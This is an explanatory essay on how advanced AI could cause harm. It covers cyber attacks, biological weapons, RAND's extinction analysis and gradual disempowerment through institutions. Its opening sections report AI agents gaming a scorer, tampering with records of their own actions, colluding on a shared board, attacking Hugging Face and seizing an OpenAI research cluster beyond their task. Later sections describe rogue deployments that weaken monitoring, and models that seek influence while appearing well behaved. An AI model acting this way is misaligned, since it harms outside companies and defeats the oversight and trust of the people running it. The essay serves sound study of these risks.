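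Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened during six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of the three work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that on 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a system the agents shared for installing software, and others replied. About 1,200 agents came to use this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

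The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they tried to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The agents didn't need to do either, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the extra check.

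Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One paused because it thought it shouldn't harm a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. The attackers ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

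Nobody stopped the whole operation in a single step:

- On 12 July activity fell sharply because many agents' runs ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why so many ended at once.
- On 13 July Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
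- From 13 to 19 July agents broke further into OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.
- On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test runs. It connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day.

People could have acted much earlier. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. But the people who handled a related outage in July didn't understand its significance. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

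The incident shows that AI agents can coordinate an attack on a real company without a human directing them, but it isn't evidence that they attempted a takeover. They were trying to get a passing mark, and they focused on the scorer rather than on gaining money, followers or lasting control over anything outside the test. They tampered with records of their own actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, this was meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. Some agents sacrificed their own runs to gather information for the others. They also depended on OpenAI's computers to run. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

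Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is much more worried. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, she writes, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that the next step would be a *rogue deployment*, in which agents keep running secretly inside an AI company. She thinks frontier agents will probably be capable of one within six months of her post, published at the end of August 2026. They could then draw in newer models, weaken the monitoring and gradually gain control of the company, which governments and armies might depend on by then. She also points out that the agents in the incident hardly tried to hide from humans and could easily have tried harder.

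Cotra's wording makes clear that the percentage expresses a feeling, and most of the distance she describes lies in steps no agent has taken. One reader objected that most routes to takeover would not be available within six months, and another asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on isolated machines. But her main point doesn't depend on the percentage. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the group, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

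The attackers' motives are also uncertain. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran some of the attackers. It sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### Defenders and repairs

Most of the test results come from networks that nobody was defending. AISI says The Last Ones and Cooling Tower lack active defenders and defensive tools, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh therefore warned against reading that result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

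Irregular's results suggest that AI models may be improving more slowly at staying hidden than at breaking in. On its shorter exercises, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% at evading detection, up from 51%. One set of exercises is limited evidence, but an AI that has to remain secret for months needs to be good at evading detection at least as much as it needs to be good at breaking in.

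Defenders can use the same models. OpenAI and Irregular both said they were reporting the previously unknown flaws Astra had found so that the software's makers could repair them. Once a repair is available, an attack that depends on the flaw stops working on every machine that has the repair installed. This gives an attacker a reason to save its best discoveries and use many of them together, but waiting gives defenders more time to find the same flaws before the attack.

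However, many organisations are slow to install fixes. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the NCSC's annual review found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Energy companies and others also run old equipment that is hard to repair or replace. In December 2026 the British prime minister described an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions as "AI-enabled", and CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that some of the department's services were still offline a week later. The US National Security Agency warned in the same week that AI discoveries might weaken the encryption that protects banking and government secrets. Weakened encryption would be much harder to repair than a bug in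 one program, because many systems rely on the same mathematics.

Defensive AI also helps only if it works for the defenders. A model guarding a network would make an attack easier if it shared the attacker's aims or could be persuaded as easily as some of the Hugging Face agents were.

### Cyber attacks in a real war

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many analysts expected cyber attacks to cripple the country. Earlier attacks gave them some reason to. In December 2015, hackers linked to Russia had cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Engineers restored it within six hours, partly by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. In 2017, malware that Russian military intelligence aimed at Ukraine did around $10 billion of damage worldwide and also hit some Russian companies.

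Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine began with a cyberattack that disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe. It also cut remote monitoring of 5,800 German wind turbines, which kept generating electricity. Destructive malware hit hundreds of computers in Ukrainian organisations. In April 2022, Ukrainian defenders stopped another attempt to black out part of the grid. The most disruptive attack on civilians was probably the one in December 2023 that left Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, unable to serve about 24 million customers for days.

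None of these cyber attacks did nearly as much damage as explosives. By November 2022, Russian missiles and drones had put nearly half of Ukraine's energy system out of action. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace concluded the following month that destructive cyber attacks had perhaps helped Russia modestly at the start of the invasion and had done negligible damage since. Ukraine had years of practice with such attacks and a lot of foreign help. It could also restore computers from backups held abroad, whereas a destroyed transformer takes months to replace.

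The comparison only partly applies to AI. Bateman thought Russia had too few skilled hackers to keep up the pace of its first weeks, and preparing a serious attack took them months. Hundreds of AI agents working together could remove much of that shortage. But they wouldn't change how quickly an engineer can reach a substation, so an AI that relied on blackouts would have to cause new ones faster than people could restore power, or use the first few hours to do something people couldn't undo.

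## Biological weapons compared with other means of mass killing

An AI that wanted to make sure people never recovered would need something more lasting than a cyber attack, such as mass killing, because an electricity company can repair a substation within hours. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad worries among experts, that humans will turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon and that they will lose control of it. In either case, AI could make biological weapons easier to create.

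Analysts usually rank pathogens above armies as a means of mass killing. An army grows only as fast as somebody can recruit, equip and feed it, whereas a pathogen multiplies inside the people it infects. An attacker therefore needs only a small quantity, because infected people spread it to others. If each case leads to two more, an outbreak that starts with one person passes eight billion cases after 32 rounds of infection. Real epidemics slow down long before that, because some people become immune and others stay at home. But the early growth doesn't require factories or competition with robot makers for parts such as gears.

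The 1918 influenza pandemic, which nobody spread deliberately, killed perhaps 50 million people, around five times the number of soldiers who died in the First World War.

Disease also leaves machines undamaged, whereas bombs and missiles would wreck power stations, factories and data centres, which an AI would presumably need. However, a virus may kill the technicians who keep the servers running.

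Most generals have little use for biological weapons, because a disease can't hold territory, takes time to work and may kill the soldiers who released it. Governments agreed to ban these weapons in 1972, which was probably easier because many of them didn't expect to need any. A misaligned AI would have fewer reservations about using them, unless it depended on the people who might fall ill.

### Knowledge, materials, skill and release

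Anyone who wanted to cause a pandemic would have to know what to make, get the materials, do delicate laboratory work without spoiling it or falling ill, and release the result in a way that started an epidemic instead of a few isolated cases.

AI helps most with knowledge. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, warns that AI tools for biology can reduce the expertise, time and cost of designing or making a biological weapon. The materials have to come from suppliers, and the centre notes that not all private suppliers are required to screen orders for synthetic DNA yet. Laboratory work and release are physical tasks, so an AI program would have to find people or machines to do them.

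The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with science degrees, and in the early 1990s it tried several times to spread disease in and around Tokyo. As far as investigators could tell, none of these attempts killed anyone, though the cult later killed people with a chemical weapon. An AI adviser might have corrected some of the cult's mistakes, and this kind of help is the main reason people worry about AI and biological weapons. Governments have been far more successful. The Soviet Union's secret programme employed tens of thousands of people and made biological weapons for decades.

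Even a successful release would face medical treatment, quarantines and eventually vaccines. These work best if somebody notices the outbreak early, and the Belfer Center considers outbreak detection still too reactive. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposed stronger biological surveillance and early-warning systems after an exercise in which US officials practised responding to a biological threat from advanced AI.

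### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and then tried to disprove this.

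The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate heating of the planet. It did not consider whether an AI would want to, and it did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

A RAND team considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, the team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction by any of these routes.

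Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads between them, and the world has roughly 48 million square kilometres of agricultural land. That is one warhead for every 4,000 square kilometres, an area about one and a half times the size of Luxembourg, so fallout couldn't make all of that land unusable. Vermeer adds that even if an AI targeted the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Such a nuclear war would still be the worst disaster in history, and it would destroy much of the equipment an AI runs on.

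Heating the planet was more dangerous than the team had expected. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would leave nowhere for humans to live. The team called this scenario a true extinction threat that might disprove their hypothesis.

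RAND's researchers also admitted that they couldn't see what AI would contribute to this scenario. An AI would have to run a very large chemical industry and hide its purpose throughout, which sounds even harder than building robots in secret. Scientists are also good at detecting such gases. In 2018 they reported, based on air samples, that someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned industrial gas, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. RAND's scenario involves more than 10,000 times that amount.

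### Who would be left

The team found pathogens the hardest threat to rule out. A disease that infected all eight billion people and killed 99.99% of them would leave 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A few natural diseases, such as rabies, kill almost everyone who develops symptoms, but they don't spread easily from person to person. The team judged that somebody could probably engineer a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world.

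A disease's death toll also depends on how many people it infects, so the table compares one that infects everyone with another that misses 1% of humanity.

| Share of infected people who die | Survivors if everyone is infected | Survivors if 1% of people never are |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million | 159 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 80.8 million |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | 80 million |

In the last column, making the disease deadlier soon stops mattering, because nearly all the survivors are people who never caught it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several Pacific island countries kept the virus out almost completely for about two years. People facing a disease that killed nearly everyone it infected would try much harder to isolate themselves.

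RAND therefore concluded that an AI would have to follow the pandemic with further attacks on isolated communities, which the team thought would take human helpers or generally capable robots. Few humans would be left to recruit by then, so the plan would depend on robots. An AI that wanted to kill everyone could use a pathogen instead of an army for most of the killing, but it might still need something like an army to kill the survivors.

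The total number of survivors can make humanity's prospects seem better than they would be. If one person in 10,000 survived everywhere, a town of 10,000 would have a single inhabitant, who would have to grow food and find survivors elsewhere. The Sociable quotes the team's warning that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. The team also noted that an attacker could combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill nearly everyone.

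From these scenarios the team drew up a list of what an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. The objective is the most debatable requirement, because people have driven many species to extinction without meaning to, for example by clearing forests for farmland. The team answers that none of its scenarios could happen by accident, because each would require a long and deliberate effort. That seems right for those scenarios, but it doesn't cover an AI-run economy that gradually used up the land and water people live on.

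Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. But he opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain danger. He prefers research on AI safety and steps that would also help against other dangers, such as reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching for pandemics.

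### Control without killing everyone

In June 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies such risks, published a reply titled *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The group argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. The group argued that an AI that had gained control in this way could later cause extinction by any method and over any length of time, so it would face a much lower bar than RAND had set.

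The Observatory is right about conquest, but the Rotterdam example exaggerates how easy it is. When their commander-in-chief surrendered, the Dutch had lost more than 2,000 soldiers in five days of fighting, German troops were deep inside the country, and Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. The German army could also occupy the country and enforce its orders. An AI that killed the same number of people without such an army would have no obvious way to make the rest obey.

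Pathogens are particularly unsuited to conquest. An attacker can't call off an epidemic if a city surrenders, as it could a bombing raid. An AI could threaten to release a disease, but it would have to reveal itself and convince people that the threat was real, perhaps while they could still switch it off. The deaths alone wouldn't necessarily give it power either. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, or about 0.2% of humanity. In proportion to population, that is about 15 times as many as died in Rotterdam. Governments stayed in charge throughout, and many gave themselves new powers.

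One reader objected that the Observatory's argument changed the question. RAND had deliberately studied ways of killing everyone, and a loss of control wouldn't make nuclear weapons any better at that. The reader also asked for an example of a method RAND had overlooked. The Observatory replied that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, as has happened in many genocides, and that an AI in permanent control would have billions of years to kill everyone who remained.

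This reply assumes permanent control, which is the hard part to achieve. Still, RAND's findings are little reassurance about an AI that gained power first and decided afterwards what to do with people, because Vermeer's team studied sudden attempts at extermination, and a takeover needn't begin with one.

The Observatory also complained that three scenarios can't cover everything a superintelligence might think of. That is a fair criticism of any claim that extinction is impossible, but it applies equally to every list of scenarios. Its more specific complaint about pathogens was that RAND assumed an AI would need capable robots, when it might hire or persuade people to do the work. This is a good point about the early stages, since laboratories already employ people who carry out procedures for clients they never meet, but it doesn't explain how an AI would find the last isolated communities.

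### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

The fear that AI will spread the ability to make biological weapons rests on a claim about *uplift*, meaning how much better people perform a dangerous task with an AI's help than without it. Until recently, companies had tested uplift mostly through written tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial for only one of seven AI companies. Anthropic had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with its model Claude and some with only basic internet resources. The trial didn't test laboratory skills such as keeping cells alive.

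For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. From June to August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory to attempt five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

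Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though a gap that large could still be due to chance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days earlier.

So few people finished that very little can be learned from the main comparison. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

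After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be a modest hindrance or a more than twofold improvement, although the estimated chance of at least some benefit was about 86%. People with AI also got further through the work, doing better on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers had not planned the combined analysis in advance, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one.

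The AI models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose DNA fragments and materials, and novices couldn't easily tell that the answers were wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. People who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, and the AI group found it less useful as the weeks went by.

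The trial was easier than a real attempt in one way, because the laboratory and its supplies were already there. But its results are weak evidence about current models. Participants used mid-2025 models, GPT-5 became available only towards the end, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case for the most advanced systems.

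### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic judges each new model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches one of these, *CB-1*, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had probably reached CB-1.

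The *CB-2* threshold concerns novel weapons. Anthropic used to define it in terms of help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company changed the wording in 2026, and a model must now be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold sounds considerably harder to meet.

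The wording mattered for Mythos 5 in June. In *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but places it below CB-2, which it describes as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the older wording, such a model might not have stayed below the threshold.

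In July Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same pair of ratings. Its mid-sized models changed faster than one might have guessed. At the end of June Anthropic said Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who otherwise couldn't make such weapons, though it was uncertain. By September it was treating Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

The CB-1 ratings don't contradict Hong and colleagues. The rated models are about a year newer, and treating a model as dangerous is partly a precaution that a company can take before anyone has shown that a novice would succeed in a laboratory. The ratings are also a company's judgement of its own product. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the CB-2 decision depends heavily on tests that people have to run. Such tests take time, and Anthropic released another Mythos model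 about two months after 5.1.

That model shares its underlying system with Fable 5.2, which is available to the public. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, and that organisations can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic says Fable blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version did, without weakening the protection.

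### Help for novices and help for experts

A model that is nearly useless to a novice can still be very valuable to a specialist. A novice may spend a week following a wrong answer, whereas a specialist notices the mistake and asks a better question. Specialists already have the practical skills that people in the trial picked up from videos. They are more likely to be short of time or to lack expertise in a neighbouring field, and an AI's written answers can help with both. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason AI has helped trained researchers in other studies but did so little for their own participants.

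Helping novices greatly increases the number of people who might try to make a biological weapon, including some with no reason for restraint. There are far fewer experts to help, but they are much closer to succeeding and may be able to make something worse than any known weapon. Randomized trials of undergraduates can't measure the danger of helping experts, and few specialists would volunteer for a realistic test.

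Experts are also harder to police, because much of what they ask is ordinary science. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that there were several such cases that year and that the company couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate.

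A misaligned AI acting on its own would have expert knowledge but could not do the laboratory work itself. If it hired novices, it would face many of the problems that Hong and colleagues observed, though it might do better by directing every step than by waiting for them to ask questions. Trained laboratory workers would be much more skilled, but also far more likely to recognise what they were making.

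## Control through existing institutions

An AI could also gain power without breaking any rules, because companies and governments hand it decisions for reasons of their own. People would then have no plot to discover and stop, as they would with pathogens, hacking or bribery. Karnofsky expects such handovers throughout the economy. Each one may be sensible, and people could easily reverse it early on. Later, they might no longer know how to do the work, or might be unable to manage without the AI for long enough to relearn it.

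### A ministry that stops buying for itself

A hypothetical health ministry buys supplies for public hospitals. Its 200 buyers place 100,000 orders a year and work 1,600 hours each, so they have a little over three hours for every order. These figures are only for illustration. The ministry brings in an AI system to compare prices and draft orders. The system does well, so managers let it place routine orders itself, and eventually all of them.

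| Year | What the AI does | Buyers | Staff time per order | Cost of going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts orders for buyers to approve | 200 | 3.2 hours | £5 million |
| 3 | Places routine orders | 80 | 1.3 hours | £40 million |
| 5 | Places all orders | 20 | 19 minutes | £300 million |

Checking gets weaker even if nobody is lazy. A buyer who overrules the system in year 1 usually turns out to be wrong. By year 5 the remaining staff don't have time to examine every order properly, so they check a sample, mostly against prices the system itself collected.

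Going back to human purchasing becomes hard between years 3 and 5, when the ministry lets go of the last buyers who could work without the system. Before then, managers could switch it off and have a difficult few months. Afterwards, they would have to recruit and train new buyers while hospitals ran short of supplies, and many suppliers would have replaced their own sales staff with software. The departures would appear in the accounts as an ordinary saving on salaries.

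Dependence also raises the standard of proof. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is steering contracts in a way that will eventually cost £1 billion. The expected loss is £100 million, which easily justifies going back in year 1 but not in year 5. By then the auditor would have to be more than 30% sure, and would have only a tenth of the staff to help investigate.

The British Post Office got into a similar position without any AI. Its accounting system, Horizon, showed shortfalls in branches where no money was missing, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on its data. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that earlier versions of Horizon had been unreliable. The Post Office was free to stop using Horizon, but its branches still ran on it in 2025 because they couldn't trade without it and no replacement was ready.

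Skills can also fade quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, experienced doctors there found precancerous growths in 28% of patients. Within months, they found them in 22% when working without it. This wasn't a randomized trial, so heavier workloads or different patients could explain some of the drop.

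### Christiano's two kinds of failure

By year 5 the purchasing system decides which suppliers grow and which close. It could have gained this power with or without a purpose of its own, and Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) covers both possibilities.

The first part of the essay describes a failure that doesn't require an AI that wants power. Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly, because a system can try many strategies and keep whatever raises the score. It is worse at goals that are hard to measure. People want less crime, for example, but reported crime is easier to count. A powerful system could reduce reports by discouraging complaints and hiding police failures. Similarly, investors' shares might keep rising in value while their advisers misled them about what the money was achieving.

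Christiano expects people to notice such problems at first and choose better measures. As the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to do this too, and that AI would be working towards some measure of its own. He doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, since many people would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others.

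The ministry's AI could fail this way if its managers judged it on the prices it paid. It might buy each product from the cheapest supplier until the others closed. Hospitals would then depend on one supplier for each product, which neither the ministry nor the AI had intended.

The second part does require AI systems that seek power, but their developers need not intend this. Developers keep the versions of a model that perform best in training. A model that wanted influence would also perform well, so that people would use and trust it. Tests for good behaviour may not remove such a model, because they also reward one that only appears well behaved. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce a model that seeks influence. He sees some hope because training changes a model gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right goals before it was clever enough to gain anything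 by pretending.

These systems would make themselves useful until people could no longer recover if many of them failed at once. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyber attack might then set off a chain of failures, and systems that had behaved well to keep their positions would no longer have a reason to do so. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order and it is ignored. They respond forcefully, but their response depends on the same kinds of systems and also fails.

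A much smaller failure of many systems at once occurred in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Most organisations recovered within days because staff could repair the machines by hand and do some of the work on paper in the meantime. Christiano's scenario requires that people have largely lost those options and that some of the software is working against them.

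### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the question of why institutions work for people. The paper partly attributes this to voting, strikes and boycotts, but puts more weight on the less visible fact that economies, cultures and states can't function without people.

In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. Companies make what ordinary people want because those people have money, and they have money mainly because they work. If AI did most of the work, less of the money would reach them, and companies would have less reason to make what they want.

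States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. Governments funded by oil revenue have less need to listen to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar of a government funded by taxes from AI companies.

The argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out because it needs them to spread, but AI systems could keep spreading it without them. The paper's early example is Sydney, a hostile and emotional character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate it with little prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little harm.

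All of this could happen without an AI that plans to take power or even disobeys. Companies would delegate to AI because their competitors did, and because employing people brings taxes and safety rules that don't apply to software. People would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, so human skills could decline before AI was ready to replace them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes: people might grow richer while deciding less and less, or AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities. The government could respond by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend entirely on a state that no longer needed them.

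People might keep some power as owners. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought that expects people to stay in the economy at least as investors and consumers, however much work AI does. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough, and point to the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The example shows that owners can lose influence, but it is weak evidence that they would be ruined, since many of those families stayed rich for generations.

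States also look after people they don't economically need. Most pensioners do little paid work, and governments still treat them generously because they vote. Norway has earned a lot from oil since the 1970s and remains a healthy democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whose cooperation the state still needs. Every state so far has needed more than a small fraction of its citizens, so history can't show how a state would treat them if it didn't.

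Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to both this paper and the "accumulative" hypothesis on different grounds. He points out that almost all the feedback in these scenarios makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people facing earlier technologies have organised, fought back and changed course. People may also react before a technology arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause a major upheaval before the AI exists.

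The scenarios assume too little resistance, although Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing profits to influence politics and public opinion. That might only delay a revolt. But conflict wouldn't necessarily put people back in charge, because a frightened government might automate its police sooner.

### How much people have delegated so far

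*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as in 2025.

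Agent use within these organisations is limited. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports McKinsey's finding that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT and only 3% in manufacturing. The figures also don't cover which decisions agents are allowed to make. A company can use thousands of agents to draft reports and still have people make every purchase.

The survey's staffing figures are better evidence of whether companies could go back to working without AI. In the previous survey, 32% of respondents predicted that AI would help to shrink their workforce over the following year, but only 14% now say it did. Most organisations therefore probably still employ people who could take the work back, though 39% of respondents expect cuts in the coming year. Going back may be harder with software. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying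 a product because it could build its own with coding agents, and these organisations may struggle to maintain that software without the agents.

The companies that build AI seem to have delegated more of their work to it, and they report that their models write much of their code. A company that relies on its models to write code may also rely on them to find faults in the next models.

Governments have been more cautious about giving AI formal authority. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so the legal authority stayed with a person.

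### The case for slow adoption and human control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, and will spread about as slowly. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they think the outcome depends on whether people give it power, and that people can avoid giving it too much.

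Much of their evidence is about how quickly organisations adopt AI. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or what will happen to them, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most used statistical methods that were decades old, because organisations are wary of complicated models in high-stakes decisions. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. Its designers had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as an input, so the tool was partly relying on doctors having already suspected an infection.

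In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers before they benefited much from it.

Their second argument is that people can control an AI system without approving its every decision. They concede that a person who must approve everything either does so without checking or loses out to a less careful competitor. But engineers have many other methods, such as limiting a system's access to what a task requires, making its actions reversible, auditing it regularly and having it stop automatically when something looks wrong. Stock exchanges adopted more automatic halts after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which high-speed trading programs probably played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor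 predict that controlling AI will become a growing share of people's work.

They also think competition will often favour safety. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was careful and became the market leader, while Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, partly because it lost its licence. Where competition rewards carelessness, regulation has worked before, as it did for American steamboats, meatpacking and aviation. But they exclude military AI from their analysis and acknowledge that one very powerful company could do enormous damage before going out of business.

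Some evidence from medicine supports them. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly for radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control would be enough if the AI had the wrong goals. Recent evidence on speed is mixed. Large companies adopted agents quickly between 2025 and 2026, but profits and staffing changed much less, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. However, their figure for working hours dates from before agents were common, and coding at AI companies seems to be an exception to the slow pattern.

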